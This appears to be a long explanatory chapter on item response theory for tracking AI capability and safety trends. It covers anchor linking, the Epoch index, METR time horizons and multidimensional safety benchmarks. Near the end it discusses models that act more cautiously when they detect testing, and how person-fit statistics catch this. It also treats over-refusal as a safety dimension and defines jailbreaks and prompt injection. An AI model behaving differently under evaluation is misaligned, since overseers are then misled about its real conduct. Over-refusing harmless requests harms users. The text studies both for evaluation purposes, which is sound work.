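The simplest version is the Rasch model, also called the one-parameter model. Each system has an ability θ, each item has a difficulty b, and the chance of passing depends only on the gap between them:

probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A system's chance of passing an item follows a logistic curve. It has a 50% chance of passing an item whose difficulty equals its ability, 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by e, or about 2.7.

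Suppose system A has an ability of 1 and takes an old test on which every item has a difficulty of −1. Its successor, system B, has an ability of 2 and takes a new test with a difficulty of 1.5. The model gives these failure rates:

| | Old test (−1) | New test (1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| System A (ability 1) | 12% | 62% |
| System B (ability 2) | 5% | 38% |

The developer would publish only the 12% and the 38%, which look like a tripling of failures. The item response model estimates the other two failure rates, A's on the new test and B's on the old one. B's failure rate is 7 percentage points lower than A's on the old test and 24 points lower on the new one, but its odds of failing are 63% lower on both. Converting B's ability into a failure rate on the old test gives 5%, which serves the same purpose as a standardised rate. That estimate is only as reliable as the logistic curve, because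 nobody has tested B on the old items.

The 12% and 38% rates alone don't determine the abilities. They would also fit if the new test were exactly as hard as the old one and system B's ability had fallen to −0.5. To tell the two explanations apart, the analyst needs the tests to have something in common, usually some items or systems.

### Discrimination

The two-parameter model adds a *discrimination* a for each item, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises around the item's difficulty:

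probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The research organisation Epoch AI applies this formula to whole benchmarks, treating each one as a single item. Its *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on Epoch AI's scale. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model's ability has to rise by about 35 points to take its expected score from 20% to 80%. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the same gain in score takes a rise of only about 13 points. A steeper slope makes it easier to separate similar models, but the benchmark saturates quickly, while a shallow benchmark can follow a trend for longer with less precision.

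Discrimination also affects the ability estimate for a given score. Suppose a test has two items of difficulty 0, with discriminations of 0.5 and 2. A system that passes only the first item gets an estimated ability of −0.86, and one that passes only the second gets +0.86, although both scored one out of two. The Rasch model would give them the same estimate. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, warn that evaluators can easily misread results if they don't state which theory of ability they are using. For a trend, the Rasch model is easier to explain, but it can fit badly if items differ in discrimination.

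### Choosing the zero and the unit

Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the model fits the data equally well. In the two-parameter model, doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination also leaves the fit unchanged. Whoever fits the model therefore has to choose the scale's zero and unit.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, gave WinoGrande, an older benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ratios on such a scale are meaningless, so a model that scores 165 is not 10% more capable than GPT-5. The two reference models have no error bars because their values are fixed by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

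*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that even differences on this scale are hard to interpret. As with IQ, the modelling assumptions determine the spacing, so two gains of ten points need not be equally large gains in capability. In Lewis's view, benchmark data can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, and so can't show whether progress is speeding up. That goes a little too far, because wherever the item response model fits, each unit multiplies the odds of passing by a fixed factor. But test scores can't establish that multiplying the odds by the same factor always reflects the same gain in capability, and a claim that progress has accelerated depends on that assumption much more than a ranking does.

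### Linking through anchor items

If an analyst fits a separate model to each test, each scale has its own zero, often the average difficulty of that test's items. *Anchor items* are items that both tests contain. As long as their real difficulty hasn't changed, any overall difference between their two sets of estimates comes from the scales. If the anchors average +1.0 on the old scale and −1.5 on the new one, then

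shift = 1.0 − (−1.5) = 2.5

and the analyst adds 2.5 to every difficulty and ability from the new fit. The anchors look easier on the new scale because harder items surround them. In the example above, system B would come out at −0.5 on the new scale, apparently well below system A's 1. Adding 2.5 gives its true ability of 2.

With the two-parameter model, the units may differ too. Suppose the anchors' difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.2 on the old scale and 0.8 on the new one. One new unit is then worth 1.5 old ones, and the conversion becomes

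old-scale value = 1.5 × new-scale value + 3.25

which still turns the anchors' average of −1.5 into +1.0. The analyst also divides each new discrimination by 1.5. Another option is to fit both tests together, with a single difficulty for each anchor. This uses all the data at once, but every new test then slightly changes the published abilities of old systems.

#### How many anchors

A common rule in educational testing is to keep at least 20 anchors, or a fifth of the test if that is more. Exam boards have thousands of students, however, while AI evaluators may have a few dozen systems, so they know each item's difficulty less precisely. The error in the shift is roughly

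standard deviation of the anchors' differences / √(number of anchors)

If 26 systems each try an item once, with about an even chance of passing, the standard error of the item's estimated difficulty is about 0.39. The difference between two such estimates, made from different sets of systems, has a standard error of 0.55. The shift estimated from 20 anchors then has a standard error of 0.12, compared with 0.25 for five. System B's one-unit gain would be clear with 20 anchors, but with five it would have a margin of error of about half a unit either way, before counting any error in the ability estimates.

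Running each system many times helps less than it seems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that all of an AI system's repeated attempts at a software task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the attempts were independent.

Anchors should cover the same topics as the rest of the test, and each generation of systems should pass some of them and fail others. If every new system passes an old item, the new data show that the item is easy for them but not how easy it is. A developer that replaces a test only after it is completely saturated will have few useful anchors left.

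### Anchors that drift or leak

An anchor *drifts* if its difficulty changes relative to the other items. For example, its answer may have leaked into training data, or someone may have reworded it or changed its scoring. Suppose eight of a test's ten anchors differ by 2.5 units between the two scales. The other two have leaked and are two units easier for the new systems, so they differ by 4.5. The average shift is then 2.9 instead of 2.5, which overstates every new system's ability by 0.4 units.

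To find such items, the analyst first aligns the scales using the median difference, which is still 2.5 here. The analyst then drops any anchor whose difference is far from the median, with about three standard errors as a reasonable threshold, and recalculates the shift from the rest. This check can only find anchors that differ from the others, so if every anchor leaked equally, the whole effect of the leak would look like higher ability.

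Private items help with that problem. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, has published about 15% of its 228 tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated each model's score without the public tasks. Most scores changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%.

Nearly all of that fall came from a few public tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On four of them, the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks. Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at other optimisation problems, so METR suspects that the fall mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter. An outlying anchor is a reason to investigate, because a leak and a real improvement in one skill can produce the same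 scores.

The software that runs a test can also cause drift. When METR moved to a new evaluation platform, it reran five models on the same tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only three tasks showed a statistically significant change, though with five models per task the check could only detect large shifts. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse overall on the new platform. Checking anchors would not reveal this kind of change, because it affects a system's performance across the whole test and so looks like a change in the system's ability.

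### Tests that share systems but no items

If two tests have no items in common, systems that took both can link them. If five systems have an average ability of 0.8 on the old scale and −1.7 on the new one, the shift is again 2.5. Each system must be the same version, with the same tools and settings, on both tests, and the tests must measure the same ability. If the old test was about coding and the new one is about chemistry, five systems that are better at coding will make the chemistry test look harder than it is.

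#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI links whole benchmarks in this way. Its *Overview* describes an index built from 41 benchmarks, which places models on one scale even if they were released years apart and never took the same test. Ho and colleagues' original version covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 scores, so about 80% of the possible model-benchmark pairs were missing. They excluded models with three or fewer scores. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about a model's exact ability.

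The original version estimated that the best models' ability grew by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The fit uses no release dates, so it does not assume a smooth trend over time.

Ho and colleagues think the item response model probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the early scores are close to zero, where the curve is flat. These estimates should improve as more capable AI models take the tests, which is a reason to treat the latest part of the trend as provisional.

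A single ability score also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. If most new benchmarks were about coding, Claude models would score higher on the index without improving. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some tasks are trivial for people and hard for AI, which a single scale of difficulty can't represent, and fits four abilities instead.

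Separate scores for each subject don't automatically solve this problem. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using its subject scores to assess long-term trends, because they take their difficulty values from the general index. Indexes that use the same method can also have different scales. An online profile titled *Epoch AI* reports that Anthropic runs its own version of the index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few scores link those benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's figures are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

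### Measuring difficulty without the systems

If two tests share neither items nor systems, scores alone can't link them, so the analyst needs a measure of difficulty from outside the tests. An outside measure also helps with items that no system has solved, because an item response model can't determine how difficult they are.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, calculates each item's difficulty from how it was made. The items are sequences that a system must continue, such as a list of Mediterranean countries in clockwise order. Difficulty combines the length in bits of the pattern's shortest known description with the logarithm of the number of steps a small language model needs to carry it out. Among twelve larger models, success had a rank correlation of −0.79 with this difficulty. The method must start from a known pattern, so it suits puzzles much better than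 open-ended work.

#### METR's time horizon

METR uses the time a task takes a person. For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of them, it has no usable human times and relies on experts' estimates. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that it should complete half the time. METR fits the curve

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

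where t is the human time, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is a slope. This is an item response model in which ln h is the ability and ln t the difficulty. The difficulties are fixed in advance, and the slope belongs to the model that takes the test instead of to the item. The horizon for 80% reliability is

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With a slope of 0.6, a 50% horizon of 12 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of only about 71 minutes.

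A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Models usually finish faster, so the horizon doesn't show that a model can work alone for two hours. A model with this horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

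Fitting a separate slope for each model can produce strange results. METR edited Claude Opus 4.6's real results so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improvement lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The extra successes on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, which changed the estimate for much longer tasks. Giving all the models the same slope predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any alternative METR tried.

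#### What happened when METR changed its tasks

If human time measured difficulty perfectly, METR could add and remove tasks without anchors. In January 2026 it expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, keeping 155 of the old tasks, revising 53 of those, and adding 73 new ones. It reran 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available.

| 50% horizon in minutes | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
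|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, or about 26% more doublings a year. The two trends cover slightly different sets of models, however. METR attributes the change mainly to the tasks and random variation, with a small part due to the new platform. It thinks the new tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty.

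The reruns prevented a worse error. Claude Opus 4.5 had 2.1 times GPT-5's horizon on the old tasks and 1.5 times on the new ones. Comparing Opus 4.5's new figure with GPT-5's old one would have given a ratio of 2.3, higher than on either set of tasks. All these horizons have wide intervals, such as 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 on the new tasks.

#### How reliable the times are

METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the experts' estimates are within a factor of four. Errors of this size affect the horizons much more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change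 the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is double the true value, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it could change the doubling time. This could happen if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer, and that METR called measurements above that level unreliable. In November 2026, METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some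 capabilities continue to grow exponentially. Progress was weaker on tasks that need judgement, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful.

### The October 2026 critique

METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In their October 2026 paper, Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data from before the November update, which covered 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with one flexible curve for all the systems. In their fuller model, a task can also be harder or easier than its human time predicts, and so can a group of related tasks.

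They found that difficulty hardly changes for tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes and is close to a straight line elsewhere. Suppose, using invented figures, that difficulty rises by 0.3 units from 3 minutes to 30 and by 2 units from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A system with a 3-minute horizon would then need to gain 0.3 units of ability to multiply its horizon by ten, and almost seven times as much to do so again. On METR's chart, both tenfold increases would be the same height.

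Nguyen and Fithian scored the models on how well they predicted results for groups of tasks left out of the fit. Both of their models beat the straight line on all 12 measures, but the differences for most individual systems were too small to be certain. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. The fits were nearly the same for the strongest systems. The critique therefore affects how we read the early part of METR's trend more than the recent part. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

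They also plotted the abilities from their fuller model without converting them to human time. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

They also worry that difficulty could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than those in the old suite, which a straight-line model would not reveal. They propose checking whether human time predicts success and whether equal steps in time mean the same thing along the whole scale, but they simply assume that the tasks represent real work, that one measure of ability is enough and that the human times are sound. The relationship between human time and AI success can also be weak outside software, as METR found with video-understanding tasks.

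### What carries over to safety tests

The same formula works for safety tests if each attack or harmful request is an item and resisting it counts as a pass. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, treats an attack's strength as its difficulty and proposes a bank of attacks whose difficulties evaluators have already estimated. An evaluator could then draw different attacks from the bank for each release and still report every system on one scale. (The next section covers how well such models fit real safety data.)

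A safety scale needs to measure a separate ability, because a system that answers questions well doesn't necessarily resist attacks. The chapter suggests a model with two abilities, one for ordinary performance and one for robustness, with the correlation between them estimated from the data. A rise in the Epoch index is therefore not evidence that safety has improved. The test also has to include harmless requests, because otherwise a system that refuses everything will look extremely robust.

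Anchors are harder to keep when the test items are attacks. Developers train their systems to refuse attacks that have become public, so an old attack can get easier for new systems without any general gain in robustness. It is in effect a leaked anchor, and if developers have dealt with most of the old attacks, no single one will look unusually easy compared with the rest. Private attacks that developers have never seen make better anchors than public ones. Attacks designed to defeat one particular system are also poor anchors, because their difficulty depends on which system is being tested.

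Errors in grading can also pass for differences in safety. Many safety tests use a language model as the judge, and the chapter gives the rate it will report:

measured rate = share of real failures detected × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose two systems each fail 10% of the time and the judge detects 90% of the failures. If the judge also wrongly flags 2% of the first system's safe answers and 10% of the second's, the measured failure rates are 10.8% and 18%. Because the extra false alarms are spread over the whole test, the item response model will give the second system a lower robustness estimate. To find the error, the analyst needs people to grade a sample of each system's answers.

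METR's use of human time to measure task difficulty has no obvious equivalent in safety, because the time a person takes to write a harmful answer doesn't indicate how hard it is for a model to refuse to write it.

Safety also often depends on very rare failures, where the logistic curve is least reliable. On this curve, a system seven units above an item's difficulty fails it 0.09% of the time. If systems also fail 0.5% of all items for unrelated reasons, the true rate is 0.59%, more than six times higher. METR saw models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and it doesn't report a 99% time horizon, partly because a few broken tasks could distort it. An analyst can use the curve to compare systems on attacks that succeed 10% or 50% of the time, but shouldn't use it to predict a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

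## How well item response models work on AI safety tests

An item response model can compare releases that took different safety tests only if a few underlying abilities explain which requests each system handles safely. Several teams have checked this on large sets of language models, and most found that safety has more than one dimension. This can mislead someone reading a trend more than any detail of the formula can.

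### Three dimensions in eight benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Five of the benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Of the other two, one tests truthfulness and the other uses health questions where the harm depends on context.

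The team fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, so each language model got eight ability scores. They then applied factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions that could produce the observed correlations, to the 134 models with complete results. One dimension explained 47% of the variation in the ability scores, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three after the benchmarks that defined them:

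- *Refusal strictness* combines three of the harmful-request benchmarks, including HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end.
- *Truthfulness* is almost unrelated to strictness (a correlation of 0.01).
- *Contextual harm* has a correlation of 0.65 with strictness, but doesn't show the same trade-off with answering harmless requests.

The count of three dimensions is uncertain. Some of the standard criteria favoured two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only "at least two" as a robust result. A second model, fitted directly to the individual responses, also gave clear evidence against a single dimension.

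### How one safety score can hide two changes

Models that did well on HarmBench usually did well on SORRY-Bench too (a correlation of 0.89). They usually did badly on OR-Bench-Hard, where the correlations were −0.67 and −0.77. Suppose a developer makes a chatbot stricter, with these invented results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 70% | 90% |
| Harmless requests answered | 90% | 70% |
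| Average safety score | 80% | 80% |

The chatbot now helps with a third as many harmful requests and refuses three times as many harmless ones, but its safety score hasn't changed.

The same change in a model can look like progress or decline, depending on whether a suite has more benchmarks that test refusal of harmful requests or more that test over-refusal. In the suite of eight, a developer that made its model refuse more of everything could gain 20 points on each of the five harmful-request benchmarks and lose 20 on OR-Bench-Hard. The plain average would then rise by (5 × 20 − 20) / 8 = 10 points.

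Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well 25 chosen items could reproduce the ranking of models on an average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, which measures over-refusal. The rank correlation was 0.79 with the original scores and 0.96 with OR-Bench-Hard reversed. Reversing that score makes the average more consistent, but the average then measures strictness rather than safety, because it goes up when a model refuses more harmless requests.

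The negative correlations come from comparing different models and don't prove that a developer must give up one behaviour to get the other. A release that refuses more harmful requests and answers more harmless ones has improved on both, and only separate trends for the two behaviours can show that.

### Safety benchmarks that follow reasoning ability

A safety score can also change because a model has become better at reasoning. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), fits an item response model with several ability dimensions to the results of 100 open-weight language models on 16 benchmarks. The researchers didn't include information about what each benchmark was for. The fit produced two main dimensions, which they interpret as safety and general reasoning.

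Most of the safety benchmarks followed the safety dimension, but two did not. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety. Scores on WMDP, which counts a lack of dangerous knowledge as safe, had a correlation of −0.89 with reasoning. As models reason better, a developer should expect BBQ scores to rise and WMDP scores to fall, even with no change in safety training. Ai2 notes that all 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier and that different benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

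Even a single benchmark can measure several abilities. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined four datasets in HELM Safety, a public collection of safety tests. Three were saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. The fourth, HarmBench, had results for 81 AI models on 398 usable items. An item response model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text predicted unseen HarmBench results better than any model with a single ability.

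Copyright differed most from the other categories, as it did in Ai2's analysis. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces song lyrics depends mostly on what it memorised in training. A new release that has memorised more text could therefore get a worse HarmBench score without being more likely to help with a crime.

### A study that found one dimension

By contrast, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found support for using a single ability. They gave 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of models from five developers, ten times each, for 1.9 million responses. The strongest dimension was 7.4 times as strong as the second, well above the ratio of 3 that they required. On a second dataset the ratio was only 3.3.

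These results are compatible with the others because every prompt in the main dataset was harmful, and a test with no harmless requests can't reveal a trade-off with over-refusal. The number of dimensions depends on what the test includes, so a scale that worked with one dimension may need a second when someone adds a new kind of item.

The main purpose of the study was to separate the effect of language from the effect of the prompt. For each prompt,

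difficulty in another language = difficulty in English + general effect of the language + gap specific to that prompt

Forty anchor prompts, chosen because their difficulty changed least between languages, keep the scale fixed. The model also lets each system have its own strengths and weaknesses in each language.

Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, although harmful requests are often thought to succeed more in languages with little training data. The 22 included all 16 configurations of Grok, xAI's model, which gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Lack of comprehension explains little of this difference, since a check found it in only 2.2% of Grok's responses.

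A change in the mix of languages can therefore distort a trend, and the direction depends on the system. If 30% of all attempts against Grok moved from English to Bengali, its failure rate would fall by 0.3 × 9.7 = 2.9 percentage points with no change in the model. Many GPT configurations were weakest in Swahili or Javanese, so a similar move towards those languages would make them look worse. Using the same language correction for every system would be wrong for Grok, these GPT configurations, or both.

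The fitted model can also help before a launch in a new language. Zhang and colleagues tested how often it gives a random safe response a higher probability of being safe than a random unsafe one. Guessing would score 50%. The model scored 94.0% normally and 87.5% for a language that they had left out of the fit.

### How short a safety test can be

Once the item difficulties are known, an evaluator can skip items that provide little information about a given model. In an *adaptive test*, the evaluator starts with an item of medium difficulty, updates the ability estimate after each response and picks the most informative item next.

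In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied item response models to six safety benchmarks, each with results for 29 to 82 models. They aimed for a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full benchmark among ten models left out of the fit. Where the method could reach that target, it needed at least 80% fewer items. On AIR-Bench 2024 it needed 99.9% fewer, or about six of 5,694. Using the same fixed subset for every model reduced the number of items by 80% to 99.8%.

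Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-item test for each of the three dimensions. Together, the tests use less than 2% of the suite's items, yet they ranked unseen models much as the full suite did, with correlations of 0.94 for strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. The correlations for random tests of the same length were 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so careful selection made a large difference only for truthfulness. Much of the saving comes simply from asking fewer questions, since with 50 items, random selection estimated scores at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

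A short test that ranks models well may still be too noisy to show a trend. The 192 models range from about one billion to one trillion parameters, and it is easier to rank such a varied group than to tell two consecutive releases apart. If each of two releases fails about half of 25 items chosen for it, the difference between their failure rates has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so a real improvement of 10 points would probably go unnoticed.

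Spagliardi and colleagues also report that ability estimates separate models whose scores are nearly perfect. On one benchmark of 1,000 items, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A score of 95.7% means about 43 failures and a score of 99.9% means one, so the difference between them is real. But one failure in 1,000 items is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.56%, so small differences in ability near the top mean very little.

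### Predicting the difficulty of new items

A new item has no responses to estimate its difficulty from. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to predict difficulty from an item's text. The data covered 172 language models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets, including safety tests. The paper reports that the predicted difficulties worked about as well as difficulties estimated from responses, at much lower cost.

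Predicting the difficulty of each attack could be valuable for security testing. Truong and colleagues point out that evaluators often adjust their attacks to the model they are testing. Predicted difficulties would put the results on one scale even if no two models faced the same attacks.

The danger for a trend is an error that all the new items share. If a predictor trained on older attacks underestimates the difficulty of a new kind by 0.5 units, every system tested on that kind will look 0.5 units less robust than it is, and adding more items of the same kind won't correct the error. Testing a sample of the new items on some older systems would reveal it.

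### Too few models, and too many relatives

AI evaluators have far fewer test takers than exam boards do, and often far more items. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much this matters. The researchers took item characteristics and ability distributions from six well-known benchmarks and simulated responses under three item response models. They then checked whether four estimation methods could recover the values used in the simulations, which covered 18,000 combinations of conditions.

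The older methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The faster ones could handle the size, but their item estimates and rankings were unreliable when there were few language models or when abilities were not normally distributed, which is often the case because models tend to cluster by generation and developer. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026), which applies these methods to coding agents, reports Jiang and colleagues' finding that 30 models are too few to estimate item characteristics well.

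In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to estimate four characteristics for each of 41,871 items from the results of only 12 language models. Twelve right-or-wrong results per item can't determine four numbers with any precision. The estimates stayed similar when the team refitted the network to random subsets of the items, but they might change with different language models.

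The safety studies are larger, but they can still overestimate how sharply items discriminate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their AI models into two halves, picked the 25 HarmBench items that discriminated most sharply in one half and checked them in the other. The items kept only 38% of the discrimination estimated in the first half. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised this to 76%. On another benchmark, AdvBench, it raised the figure from 28% to 68%. At 68%, a short test made from those items would still have a standard error about 1.5 times as large as the one calculated from the item response model.

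The choice of software also matters. Stewart and colleagues used a fast method from the py-irt package, which *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found substantially less accurate than the alternatives. This may explain why, in Stewart and colleagues' HarmBench analysis, a one-ability model with discrimination predicted unseen responses much worse than a simpler one without it. Their main conclusion probably still holds, because their three-ability model beat the best single-ability model in all five of their tests.

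Language models are also not independent test takers. Of the 192 models in the largest study, 36 come from Alibaba's Qwen family. Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations are mostly the same 16 models at different sampling settings. For groups of equal size m in which members' results have a correlation of ρ,

effective number of models = number of models / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With about 3.8 configurations per model and an assumed correlation of 0.8 between configurations of the same model, the 61 configurations carry roughly as much information as 19 independent models. Zhang and colleagues also fitted their model to the 16 base models alone.

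Other studies reduce duplication by choosing their models more carefully from the start. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) excludes fine-tuned and merged versions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses 114 models, and the results of any two correlate below 0.8. This selection leaves fewer models for the fit.

### Difficulties that come from past models

Tracking a trend means placing new systems on a scale built from old ones. In a post about *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the researchers warn that future models will need their own calibration and validation.

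Two checks provide limited evidence that item difficulty is stable. *RIDE* (2025) added five models to a group of 35 and found that the difficulty order of 2,000 maths problems hardly changed. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) removed each of 12 models in turn and got similar estimates. However, at least 35 of the 40 models in the first check, and 11 of the 12 in the second, were the same before and after, so the estimates could hardly have changed much. Estimating difficulty separately from older and newer models would be a much harder test. Safety items are also more likely than maths problems to change in difficulty, because developers train against them.

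The Duolingo English Test is an example of thorough item bank maintenance, but it has more test takers than any AI evaluator has models. According to *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026), its operators recalibrated the items for each period using data from hundreds of thousands of test takers and screened out unstable anchors.

New models may also outgrow the scale by passing nearly every item. When this happens, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes generating new items near the model's level and placing them on the old scale.

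### Models that behave differently in a test

An item response model assumes that each response reflects normal behaviour. If an AI system detects that it is being tested and responds more carefully, its estimated ability describes that more careful behaviour.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect this by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible on HarmBench. In some runs the instruction applied to every item, and in others only to one category of harm or to items with a trigger phrase. They then used a *person-fit* statistic, which measures how unlikely a model's pattern of responses is given its estimated ability. For example, a model would look suspicious if it refused the most persuasive requests but complied with those that are easiest to refuse.

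With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of normal models, the statistic caught 90% of runs with caution in one category and 97% of runs with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of runs with caution on every item, because these resembled a safer model. Comparing each model's ability with its earlier estimate caught 84% of those runs.

A new release has no earlier estimate, and its developer hopes to see a jump in ability. If the model behaves more safely throughout every test than in use, the trend will probably show an improvement that users never get. A better defence is to check the trend against ordinary conversations, which models rarely recognise as tests.

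The person-fit check also raises many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 models were cautious only in one category, it would flag about nine of them along with 99 normal ones. A flag is therefore a reason to look at the transcripts but isn't evidence of deception. The researchers acknowledge that models following an instruction may be easier to catch than models trained to evade detection.

### What to check before trusting an ability trend

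The analyst should first check whether the item response model predicts the newest system's responses. Overall accuracy is not enough, since Truong and colleagues found that much of it came from estimating which questions were hard. The analyst should hold back some of the new system's responses and compare predicted with actual failures separately for easy, medium and hard items. If the model predicts failure rates of 5% on easy items and 40% on hard ones, and the real figures are 15% and 30%, the average may look right even though the predicted failure rate rises too steeply with difficulty.

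The analyst should then fit a second dimension and see whether it improves predictions for unseen responses. If it does, or if two groups of items are negatively correlated, each group should have its own trend. Harmful and harmless requests should have separate trends in any case.

Analysts need to check whether the anchors keep the same difficulty across generations of systems. They estimate each anchor's difficulty separately from the older and the newer systems, put the two sets of estimates on the same scale and drop the anchors whose difficulty changed. They can also simulate responses from the fitted model, with the same number of systems and items, to see how much the difficulties shift by chance, as Jiang and colleagues advise and Bulut did.

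Finally, analysts should refit the whole scale with the new systems included. Suppose two old releases were 1.0 unit apart before the refit and are 0.6 apart after it. Those releases did not change, so the scale itself shifted by 0.4, and a reported gain of 0.4 for the latest release is no larger than that shift. Outsiders can make these checks only if developers publish the result for every item, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends.

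## Measuring safety against attackers who improve

People who attack AI systems adapt their methods to each defence, unlike the weather and traffic that a car's software has to handle. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes two years of attacking leading models for the UK AI Security Institute. Each time developers improved their safeguards, the institute's testers came up with more sophisticated attacks. A fixed set of attacks therefore stops representing the threat after a while.

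Most of the figures come from two kinds of attack. A *jailbreak* gets a model to help with something its developer trained it to refuse. A *prompt injection* tries to override the instructions an AI agent is meant to follow, often through a web page or email that the agent reads. Testers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that succeed.

### What an attack success rate depends on

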